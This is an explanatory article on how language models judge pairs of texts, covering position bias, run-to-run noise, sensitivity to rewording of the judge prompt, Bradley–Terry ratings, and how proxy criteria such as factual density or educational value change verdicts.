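# How the wording of a quality criterion changes a language model's choice between two texts

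## How a language model chooses between two texts

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read two texts and name the better one. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The model is the judge, its choice for one pair is the verdict, and the criterion is the wording in the prompt that specifies what to compare the texts on. A criterion can be as broad as "which text is better?" or as narrow as "which text contains more facts?". Changing the criterion can change the verdict, with or without good reason, which matters because people act on the verdicts.

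The best-known use of language models' verdicts on pairs of texts is ranking AI systems. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes how leaderboards usually work: two systems respond to the same instruction, a language model or a person picks the better response, and a formula turns many such wins into ratings. Verdicts can also be used to train another model, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used them to choose training data. They had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of text snippets on each of four criteria, then trained a small model on the verdicts so that it could rate a collection of 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Outside AI development, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses comparisons to place texts on scales such as the negativity of advertisements.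 *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes ranking research papers this way, so that extra reviewers go to the borderline ones.

### The prompt and the answer

A judge prompt contains a criterion, the two texts and an answer format. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare AI-written summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Their prompt contains the article, the two summaries, the question "Which summary do you prefer?" and instructions to return a small machine-readable record with the letter of the preferred summary and the strength of the preference, from 1 (slight) to 3 (significant). Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used a shorter prompt with instructions to compare two answers, select the better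 one and respond with only the number 1 or 2.

Both are examples of pairwise judging. In pointwise judging, the model scores one text on its own, say from 1 to 10. The two methods can give different results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes cases where a judge seems to clearly prefer one of two texts although its separate scores for them are almost the same. Pairwise judging is popular partly because several studies found it more reliable than scoring, at least with stronger judges.

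When a language model answers only "A" or "B", the letter doesn't show how close the choice was. One way to find out is to look at the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the prompt demands a single letter, the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that point show which text the model favors and how strongly. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.27, "B" has 0.63, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. Dropping the other tokens and rescaling gives B a probability of 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70.

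Not every provider makes these numbers available. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the grounds that closed models do not expose the numbers. However, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, obtained them from GPT-4o, a closed model. Where the numbers are unavailable, one can estimate them by sending the same prompt several times with some randomness switched on and counting the answers. Seven answers of "B" out of ten give the same 0.70, though the estimate is less precise.

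Token probabilities are much less informative if the judge explains itself before answering. When GPT-4o chose between two responses directly, Wang and colleagues measured an average spread (standard deviation) of 0.065 in its verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model wrote a short explanation first, the spread fell to 0.002. By the time the model reaches the letter, its explanation has determined the choice. The probability therefore reflects only that explanation, even though a different one might have led to the other choice.

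### Position bias and the two orders

A language model judging two texts may change its verdict when the texts swap places in the prompt. Their order doesn't affect which is better, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The cause is position bias, a tendency to choose a text because of where it stands in the prompt. These reversals happen often enough to make a verdict from a single order unreliable.

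With ties forbidden, the judges that Zarei and colleagues tested changed their choice on between 24% and 53% of pairs when the order of the texts was swapped. Those pairs were hard because the summaries were matched in length and close to paraphrases of one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency of 25%, 44% and 76% for three small judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. Newer and larger models still have the problem. In *mimeo* (2026), which allowed ties, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. In one experiment, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra-pro did so on 72% of pairs when asked about quality and 54% when asked about "alignment", the paper's other question. A judge's consistency under one criterion therefore doesn't carry over to another.

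The favoured position also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on a standard set of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second text in both orders on 794 pairs and the first text in both orders on one pair. The layout of the prompt can reverse a model's preference. When the article was above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs. When the article was below them, it picked the second summary in both orders on 26% of pairs and the first on 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tried, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

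Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the average lean of each of 21 judges, which is the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that go to the first position. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge that wrongly favours the first position on some pairs and the second on equally many has a lean of zero, so a small lean doesn't show that position has little effect on a judge's choices. The flip rate would reveal this bias. It is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes between two conditions, here the two orders of the texts.

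Repeating the prompt does not expose position bias either, because a judge that always picked the first text would give the same answer every time. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with repeat reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10.

Most of the trouble sits in close pairs, those whose two texts human raters place near each other in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) sorts pairs by the gap between their human ratings and finds position bias mainly where the gap is small. This fits the reading that Zarei and colleagues give, that position is what a judge falls back on when it can hardly tell the texts apart. (Among their own pairs, the ones that flipped were barely more similar in wording than the ones that did not, but then nearly all of their pairs were similar.)

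The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the two probabilities. Suppose the judge gives text B a probability of 0.82 when B comes after text A and 0.38 when B comes before it. Asking only once would give B in the first case and A in the second. The average is (0.82 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.60, so the verdict is B by a modest margin.

If only the letters are recorded, the same two calls disagree, and the natural rule is to record a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests this rule and reports a gain of 4.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with gains for three other judges too small to distinguish from chance. Averaging the probabilities before deciding keeps more information, since a probability of 0.82 favors one text more strongly than 0.38 favors the other. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small judge with severe position bias, and found that its accuracy on a standard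 test was 73.1% when they merged the two orders before deciding, compared with 56.7% when they decided in each order and then merged.

If the judge is always certain that the second text is better, averaging over the two orders doesn't show which text it prefers, because the two probabilities for B are 1 and 0 and their average is 0.5. A more consistent judge helps. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that a 4-billion-parameter model's consistency across the two orders rose from about 83% to 91% when it reasoned before answering. But as with the explanations discussed earlier, reasoning can also make the probability less informative.

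### From verdicts to ratings

A thousand texts make about half a million pairs, and nobody wants half a million separate verdicts as the end product. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, condenses verdicts into one number per text. If s_A and s_B are the ratings of A and B, then

P(B beats A) = sigmoid(s_B − s_A), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the two texts have equal ratings, the probability that B wins is 0.5. If B's rating is 1 higher than A's, then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1 / 1.37, or about 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every rating doesn't change it. Leaderboards often convert the ratings to Elo points, the units of chess ratings, and a gap of 1 then becomes about 174 points.

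Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A and B were the only texts and B won 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their ratings would be about 1. With many texts, the model can also predict results for pairs that no judge has compared. If B is rated 1 above A, and C is rated 1 above B, then C should beat A 88% of the time.

The formula also shows why averaging the two orders works. The probabilities in the example above, 0.82 and 0.38, follow if B is truly 0.5 ahead and being second adds a bonus of 1: sigmoid(0.5 + 1) = 0.82 and sigmoid(0.5 − 1) = 0.38. Without the bonus, the probability would be sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62. The average, 0.60, is on the correct side of one half but slightly too close to it. The average is always on the correct side if the bonus is the same in both orders, but a real judge's bonus may differ between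 them.

One can fit the ratings to plain wins and losses or to the verdict probabilities. Probabilities carry more detail, but Qian and colleagues found that for a single judge, plain wins often gave a ranking at least as close to the human one. They attribute this to contradictions among a judge's own probabilities. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of ratings can reproduce that cycle. When they pooled eight judges, much of the noise cancelled out and the probabilities gave a ranking closer to the human one than plain wins did.

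A rating applies only to the criterion the model used to compare the texts. The same text can rate near the top of a scale built from answers to "which text is better?" and near the bottom of one built from answers to "which text contains more facts?" without either rating being wrong.

### Three ways to change a criterion

Two passages, invented for illustration, make this concrete. Both are about tides. The figures passage reads:

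High tides on most coasts come 12 hours and 25 minutes apart. The Moon, 384,400 km away on average, is the main cause. The Sun's tidal force is 46% as strong. Spring tides return every 14.8 days. In Canada's Bay of Fundy the water can rise 16 metres, compared with less than 1 metre in mid-ocean.

The explanation passage reads:

The Moon pulls harder on the side of the Earth that faces it than on the far side. This difference stretches the oceans into two bulges, one under the Moon and one opposite. As the Earth turns, a coast passes through both bulges, so most coasts have two high tides a day.

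Which of two passages about tides is "better" depends on the reader's purpose, which the word doesn't specify. Someone who wants to know why tides happen would choose the passage that explains them, and someone writing quiz questions would choose the passage that gives figures.

A paraphrase is a rewording meant to ask for the same decision. For example, "Which of these two texts is of higher quality?" is a paraphrase of "Which text is better?". The judge should give the same answer to both questions, even about a pair as debatable as this one. Human readers decide whether a rewording is a paraphrase, and they can disagree. "Which text do you prefer?" is arguably a different question, because a person can prefer the worse text.

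A changed standard still covers overall quality but defines it more exactly. It may be stricter ("count any unexplained figure as a fault"), more detailed, or divided into parts such as accuracy, clarity and completeness. Such a set of written criteria is called a rubric. The change may alter some of the model's verdicts, probably first on pairs of texts that are close in quality. The model should still choose a text that is better in every respect.

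A proxy criterion replaces overall quality with a more specific quality. "Which text contains more facts?" favors the figures passage, which anyone can check by counting. "Which text would teach a beginner more?" favors the other text. Across a varied collection of texts, changing the criterion should change many verdicts, and Wettig and colleagues found only weak correlations between verdicts under their four criteria. Some researchers want to measure the specific quality itself. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), the judge chooses which of two abstracts makes the stronger or more sensational claims, and a verdict on which abstract is better would be useless for that purpose.

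A judge can respond too much or too little to the wording of a criterion. It responds too much if a paraphrase reverses its verdicts, because the ranking then depends on which of several equivalent sentences someone happened to type. It responds too little if it gives the same verdicts for "more facts" as for "better", because its fact ratings are then mislabeled quality ratings. A test that uses only paraphrases will miss the second failure. For example, a judge that always picks the longer text has a flip rate of zero under paraphrase, which looks excellent, but its flip rate is also zero under every proxy.

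Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same, so measuring the effect of a new wording also requires a baseline. Zarei and colleagues added a third permitted answer, "Equal", without changing anything else in the request. In cases where the judge named a winner under both prompts, the winner changed 10% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" on just one of 1,200 pairs in the article-first layout, yet the share of pairs on which its verdicts in the two orders disagreed rose from 53% to 70%. They then sent identical prompts repeatedly, with the summaries placed first. GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts between repeats and 24% after the change of prompt, so the prompt accounts for nearly all of those changes. GPT-5-mini changed 11% to 13% between repeats and 15% after the change of prompt. For that judge, a flip rate of 15% under a new criterion would be very weak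 evidence that the criterion had an effect.

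## Asking for the same thing in different words

Researchers measure how much a paraphrase matters by comparing its effect with repeat agreement, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict when the identical prompt is repeated.

### How often a judge repeats its verdict

Language models normally pick each token at random, giving more likely tokens a better chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token. *The Coin Flip Judge?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1, their default. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from that pair's most common verdict.

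The paper's flip rate, the share of verdicts that go against the majority, understates how often two runs disagree. If 10 of 50 verdicts go against the majority, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs picked at random disagree about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Applying the same formula to the paper's results for each pair gives a disagreement rate of at least 18% for both judges.

GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 pairs, but on another 8, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, with average scores above 9 out of 10 for both answers, so a more varied collection would probably produce fewer reversals. The order of the answers was also shuffled between runs, so position bias may account for some of the reversals.

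At temperature zero, the paper's figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It stayed above zero probably because a server handles many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change how it rounds numbers. If "A" and "B" are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) considers this the probable cause but did not test it. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, always with the texts in the same order. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts used to rank chatbots, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, compared with 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's reversals came from about one in eight comparisons. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random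 choices.

### How JudgeSense separates wording from noise

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses repeat agreement to test 25 judges on 880 items, drawn from collections that people had already labeled and divided into four tasks. Two tasks are pairwise. In the preference task (130 items), the judge picks the better of two chatbot responses, and in the relevance task (250 items), it picks the passage more relevant to a search query about COVID-19. The other two tasks are pointwise and have 250 items each. In one, the judge says whether a statement is factually correct, and in the other, it rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

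Each task has five instructions that are meant to ask for the same decision, and each item comes with two of the five. One instruction in the preference task reads:

> Which response to "{query}" is better? Answer A or B only.

Another begins as follows, and then also asks for A or B:

> For the question "{query}", which response is of higher quality?

The user's question replaces {query}, and the two responses follow. Only the instruction changes between the two prompts. The judge receives each prompt twice, so every item produces four answers, from which the authors calculate three numbers:

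1. Agreement across wordings, which they call the Judge Sensitivity Score, is the share of items on which the judge gives the same answer under both instructions.
2. Repeat agreement is the share on which it gives the same answer to the same prompt twice, averaged over the two instructions.
3. The main result is the first number minus the second. It is negative if rewording changes more answers than repetition does.

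Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 0.956 across wordings on the factuality task and 1.000 on repetition. The difference is −0.044, so rewording changed about 4 answers in 100 and repetition changed none. This calculation doesn't use the human labels, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score perfectly, but the spread of answers showed that no judge came close to doing that.

The subtraction removes noise, but it can also make a noisy judge look stable. Suppose that, on one pair, a judge picks text A with probability p under the first wording and q under the second. The chance that the two wordings agree is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Average repeat agreement is ½[p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²]. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

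expected difference = −(p − q)².

Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general version for any number of possible answers, −½ Σ(p_k − q_k)², where p_k and q_k are the probabilities of answer k under the two wordings.

A judge that always picks A under one wording and always picks B under the other scores −1, the worst possible score. A judge that picks A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other scores only −0.04, even though its more likely verdict has also reversed. Rewording matters little to someone who asks once, because two runs of the same prompt would already disagree 48% of the time and rewording raises that to 52%. But someone who sends each prompt many times and takes the majority verdict will get A from one wording and B from the other.

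A model can appear less sensitive to wording when its repeated answers become less consistent. The researchers tested Haiku a second time through an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out tasks, which in this case gave them no control over temperature. On factuality, agreement across wordings fell from 0.956 to 0.900, but repeat agreement fell further, from 1.000 to 0.910. Haiku's apparent sensitivity to wording, the difference between the two, therefore shrank from −0.044 to −0.010. To limit this effect, the researchers left out of their averages any result with repeat agreement below 0.90, which removed 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task.

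### How much agreement rewording costs

Average agreement fell on all four tasks:

| Task | Permitted answers | Judges included | Average difference | Loss shown to exceed 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | −0.045 | No |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | −0.034 | No |

On the preference task, rewording changed about 4.5 more verdicts per 100 than repetition did. A test against zero would show little, because by the formula above, the expected difference is negative whenever two wordings produce different probabilities, however slightly. The last column therefore uses 0.02, which the paper treats as the smallest loss that matters. This threshold was chosen after the first judge's results were known.

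They also grouped the judges by company, since the 25 models come from only eight companies and seven are from Alibaba. Models from one company share training data and methods, so a weakness shared by all seven Alibaba judges doesn't count as seven independent pieces of evidence. Grouping widens the margin of error, and the preference result then narrowly misses the 0.02 threshold, while the relevance result misses it by more. Both averages are still distinguishable from zero, but whether rewording has a practically important effect on pairwise verdicts remains unsettled.

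Part of the contrast between tasks comes from the number of permitted answers. A five-point scale has more boundaries for a rating to cross, and most of the changed coherence ratings moved by a single point. When the authors merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the coherence loss shrank from 0.181 to 0.074. A choice between A and B also has only one boundary, so it can hide changes. If a new wording lowers the probability of B from 0.95 to 0.60, a judge at temperature zero still answers B. The JudgeSense score doesn't reflect that shift because it uses only the final answers, but token probabilities would show it.

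The averages also don't show how much the judges differ. On the preference task, Google's Gemma 4 31B agreed with itself 99.6% of the time across wordings and 99.6% on repetition, for a difference of −0.004. Meta's Llama 4 Scout agreed with itself 84.6% of the time across wordings and 93.8% on repetition, for a difference of −0.131. (Subtracting Scout's percentages gives −0.092 instead, because the percentages cover both orders of the responses and the reported difference covers only one.) Gemma also matched the human preferences more often than any other judge, at 89%, so its stability didn't come with lower accuracy. Anyone worried about wording would gain more by replacing Scout with Gemma than by refining Scout's prompt.

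Model size predicted stability poorly. Among three Qwen 3 models, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.004 on relevance and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.036, but the larger model did better on preference.

The weakest point of JudgeSense is the assumption that its wordings are equivalent. No person or independent model checked this for the current version. JudgeSense used a program to confirm that paired instructions request the same set of answers, that none reverses the meaning of "yes" and "no", and that no two are near-duplicates. These checks can't show whether "correct" and "accurate" mean the same thing to a reader. JudgeSense acknowledges this and prints all twenty instructions so readers can judge for themselves. The test also covers only English and includes no OpenAI models.

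The current version replaces one that the authors withdrew after reviewers found serious defects. The withdrawn version described its 75 items as coming from existing benchmarks, but they were written into the program's code. It always put the correct response first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. One factuality instruction swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", which made a judge that understood both wordings look inconsistent. The authors also retracted the claim that the task matters more than the choice of judge, which they had based on three models from one company. The withdrawn version's figures should not be used.

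### Looser paraphrases

The five preference instructions in JudgeSense are very similar. Three ask for the "better" response, one for the response "of higher quality" and one for the "stronger" response. Prompts that two people wrote independently would differ much more, so the losses might be larger.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* includes a small test of two prompts that it calls semantically equivalent. Two judges each compared ten pairs of answers, judging every pair 20 times under each prompt. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Chance could explain perhaps one or two of those changes, since the paper estimates that a majority of 20 runs matches a majority of 50 about 97% of the time.

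However, the two prompts differ in more than wording. The first lists overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness as criteria. The second asks which response better satisfies the user's request and tells the judge to think step by step. Listing criteria makes a prompt more like a rubric, and rubrics that are stricter or require evidence first may change verdicts for good reason. The 25% figure therefore describes what can happen when someone swaps one reasonable prompt for another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

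In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took published judge prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. To check whether the wordings were equivalent, they had three people rate how far each pair of prompts required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The LLM judges scored single texts, so the results apply directly only to pointwise judging.

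The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 for five models given identical prompts at a temperature close to zero. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 according to the results table, but 0.24 according to the text of the paper. Both figures are much lower than 0.89, but randomness alone had a similar effect, since kappa was only 0.39 with identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7. People given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, but the researchers rescaled the human figures without explaining how, so the comparison with the models is uncertain.

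Some of the disagreement may come from real differences in meaning. The criterion in one original prompt is whether a response is "understandable", while in its paraphrase it is whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A reader can understand a difficult text with effort, so the paraphrase is arguably stricter, and Subasic and colleagues suggest that the extra words may have this effect. A stricter criterion turns some "yes" answers into "no" in pointwise judging, but in pairwise judging it applies to both texts, so the clearer one should still win. Loose paraphrasing should therefore change pairwise verdicts less than it changes scores. The two pairwise tasks in JudgeSense did have the smallest losses, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this result to confirm the explanation.

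Rewording had much less effect on how well the scores matched human ratings overall. On three datasets, the best wording raised the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings by at most 0.02 over the original. Different wordings led to about the same number of mistakes but not the same ones, which suggests averaging. When the researchers averaged the scores from all five wordings, the correlation rose to between 0.54 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Averaging requires no human ratings, unlike choosing a wording by human labels, but it takes five times as many calls. The study didn't test whether another use of five calls would have helped as much.

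Rankings of AI systems were less predictable. The researchers ranked four systems under each of the five wordings, using 100 items per task. On one dialogue task, the ranking was the same under all five wordings. On a task about factual correctness, 43% of the systems' positions changed from one wording to another, and GPT-4o ranged from first place to third.

### The dispute over rigid scoring

Researchers have long reported that rewording benchmark questions changes AI systems' scores. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A model may phrase the same answer differently when the prompt changes, and a scoring program may not recognize it. For example, if the expected answer is "50 years", a program that counts matching words gives "Fifty years" only half credit.

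The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompts each, scoring the answers first with the usual programs and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and ignores what it would write. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across the twelve prompts of 0.28 under that method and 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between rankings of four open-weight models under different prompts rose from 0.30 with the usual method to 0.92 with the judge.

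The mathematics benchmark also supports this argument. Its scoring program can recognize equal expressions that are written differently, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. So a program can score answers reliably if it doesn't require an exact match.

Some sensitivity to wording remained even when people did the scoring. Annotators checked answers to 300 questions, each asked with all twelve prompts. The answers were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%. Gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out, so a steady average accuracy doesn't show that the model ignored the wording.

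Bellibatlu and colleagues correctly reply that this research compares ways of scoring a model and does not establish how sensitive the judge is to wording. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions for the models under test, but not the judge's instructions. Their judge also had an easier task than choosing the better of two texts, because its prompt contained the correct answer and it only had to decide whether the model's answer matched.

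Judges can be sensitive to wording even when they are given the correct answer. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, one set of prompts supplied the correct answer and asked for a correctness score from 1 to 5. Agreement across wordings was 0.47, higher than for most of the more subjective criteria but far below the 0.89 for identical prompts. The wider scale probably explains some of the gap. Replacing a rigid program with a judge can therefore remove one source of sensitivity but introduce sensitivity to the wording of the judge's prompt.

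Rigid scoring can also distort tests of judges. JudgeSense counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, even if the judge's preference never changed. On the relevance task, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to one wording of each item were unreadable, compared with 12% for the other wording. The paper treats this result as weak evidence about sensitivity to wording and leaves it out of the average, but it includes milder cases. Gemma 4 31B was almost perfectly consistent on preference, but it gave unreadable answers to 9% of the relevance prompts, and its agreement across wordings there was only 0.866. Trouble with the answer format may therefore explain some of the average loss of agreement on pairwise tasks.

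Software can largely prevent unreadable verdicts by forcing the judge to fill in a fixed form. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the model kept writing until it hit the length limit. In the main study, every judge had to fill in a form with an explanation and a verdict, and at least 99.8% of the verdicts were readable.

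## Replacing "better" with density, educational value or difficulty

Unlike a paraphrase, a proxy criterion should change many verdicts. Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge texts by four such criteria. They published the wording, the correlations between the verdicts, and the results of training models on the texts that each criterion favored. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its mistakes may not carry over to current judges, but studies with newer judges still use versions of the criteria.

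### Four questions in place of one

Wettig and colleagues wanted criteria that suit many kinds of text, need some understanding of the content, rarely produce ties and complement one another. They settled on four questions:

- **Writing style:** "Which text has a more polished and beautiful writing style?"
- **Facts and trivia:** "Which text contains more facts and trivia?" The prompt adds a preference for specific and obscure facts over common knowledge.
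- **Educational value:** "Which text has more educational value?" The prompt gives clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, and questions with answers as examples.
- **Required expertise:** "Which text requires greater expertise and prerequisite knowledge to understand it?"

The two snippets in a pair had the same length, so the one with more facts was also the denser one. The expertise question covers only difficulty that comes from missing knowledge. A badly written text on a simple subject is hard to read but requires no expertise.

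Single words changed the model's choices. "Beautiful" favored literary writing and "polished" favored academic writing, so the style question asks for two somewhat different things. Adding "trivia" steered GPT-3.5 toward facts about niche topics and fictional worlds, so a list of minor characters from a fantasy series could beat a summary of basic chemistry. The researchers noticed these effects while trying wordings on a few examples, so the size of each effect is unknown.

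The examples in the educational question narrow it too. Step-by-step reasoning was included partly because it resembles a technique for getting language models to reason before they answer. A good story can also teach, but nothing in the wording suggests stories.

To test the prompts, the researchers collected texts that they thought clearly had or lacked each quality, and GPT-3.5's choices mostly matched their judgments. The examples show how different they meant the criteria to be. Textbook explanations are among the examples of low factual density, but science textbooks are among those of high educational value. Wikipedia articles are among the examples of high factual density, but niche Wikipedia articles are examples of low educational value.

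Each of the two invented passages about tides wins on two of the four questions. The verdicts below are what a careful reader would probably say, and no judge produced them.

| Criterion | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Explanation, narrowly | Each sentence leads to the next, while the figures read like a list |
| Facts and trivia | Figures | Six measurements and a detail about the Bay of Fundy |
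| Educational value | Explanation | It gives the cause of tides step by step |
| Required expertise | Figures, narrowly | It mentions "tidal force" and "spring tides" without explaining them |

The expertise verdict is not a compliment, since a beginner would be better off with the text that loses.

### How many verdicts a proxy reverses

Most of the correlations between GPT-3.5's choices under different criteria were between 0.45 and 0.55. The exception was the correlation between required expertise and writing style, which was 0.29. A correlation of 1 would mean two criteria always favor the same text, and 0 would mean the choice under one criterion doesn't help predict the choice under the other.

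A short calculation turns a correlation into a share of reversed verdicts. Code each verdict as +1 if the judge picks text B and −1 if it picks text A. For any pair of texts, multiply the verdict under one criterion by the verdict under the other. The product is +1 if the two agree and −1 if they disagree. If A and B each win half the time under both criteria, which random placement roughly ensures, the correlation r is the average of these products. With a share d of reversed verdicts, that average is (1 − d) − d, so

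r = 1 − 2d, and d = (1 − r) / 2.

The second criterion reverses 25% of the verdicts at r = 0.5 and about 36% at r = 0.29. Unrelated criteria would reverse 50%, the rate at which two coin flips disagree.

These percentages are approximations because Wettig and colleagues correlated confidences, not verdicts. They asked GPT-3.5 about each pair many times in both orders, and the confidence is the share of answers that chose a given text. If the confidences followed a bell curve centered on one half, a correlation of 0.5 would correspond to 33% reversed verdicts and a correlation of 0.29 to 41%. But most confidences were far from one half, with GPT-3.5 choosing the same text at least 75% of the time on 67% to 75% of pairs, depending on the criterion. The true shares of reversed verdicts therefore probably lie between the two sets of estimates.

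In the JudgeSense experiment, by comparison, rewording the preference question changed about 4.5 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same question did. The figures for proxies include some noise and come from different judges and texts, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that judges respond much more to a new criterion than to a new wording of the old one, as they should.

None of the four questions is about overall quality, so the correlations don't show how often a proxy would favor a different text than a judgment of overall quality would. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *DataMan*. They used GPT-4 to score single texts from 1 to 5 on 13 specific criteria and on overall quality, then trained a small model to reproduce the scores. They compared the overall scores of 58,824 documents with the ratings from the four questions. The top ten documents in each ranking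 tended to have high overall scores, and the bottom ten tended to have low ones. Ten documents from the middle had nearly identical ratings, but their overall scores ranged from 3 to 5.

Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that pairwise ratings can't separate texts of similar quality. Another explanation is that the criteria measure different things. Spam scores low on almost every scale and a good encyclopedia article scores high on most, so rankings by density and by quality will agree at the extremes. Between the extremes, the number of facts in a text predicts its quality much less well.

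A judge can also make two criteria look more alike than they are. In *DETECT* (2025), which covers simplified German texts, the correlation between scores for simplicity and scores for preserving the meaning was above 0.8 for language models, compared with 0.25 for humans. If something similar happened with GPT-3.5, people answering the four questions would reverse more verdicts than the calculation suggests.

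### Proxies that miss their target

Some texts rated highly for educational value were about education but taught nothing. Wettig and colleagues found pages about schools and universities among them, and suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge might fix the problem.

The same preference appears in a larger test, which used the ratings to select 10% of a collection of web pages with known topics, favoring pages with high ratings. A criterion with no preference for a topic would keep about 10% of the pages on it. Educational value kept 15% of the pages about students and schools and 17% of those linked to classroom teachers, but only 6% of those linked to bands. These rates show that selecting texts by educational value also selects by subject, but they don't prove a mistake on their own, since a teacher's website may well teach more than a band's.

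Presentation can also raise an educational score. FineWeb-Edu is a large collection of educational web pages selected with a small classifier. The classifier was trained on a sample of pages that a language model had scored from 0 to 5 for educational value. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had another model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. The average rose more with two similar classifiers, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. Between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages passed a cutoff of 3 even though the originals had scored 2 or lower.

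Part of that increase may be deserved, because better organization can make the same information easier to learn. But the scores also seem too high. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the instructions written for the language model, and their average rating was 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. These were the documents whose classifier scores had changed the most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. In a pairwise comparison, a bonus for Wikipedia style would cancel out if both texts had that style, but it would distort a comparison between an encyclopedia article and a forum post.

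A proxy can also fail when the judge applies it correctly, because it may not be the quality the user cares about. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out that legal analysis and technical specifications may contain careful reasoning but score low for educational value because they aren't written as lessons. A page can also teach well and still be out of date or full of advertising.

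### Useful for training, or good to read

Wettig and colleagues wanted to know which texts a language model learns most from. For each criterion, they selected 30 billion tokens of text and trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. They tested each model on ten tasks covering reading comprehension, common sense and world knowledge.

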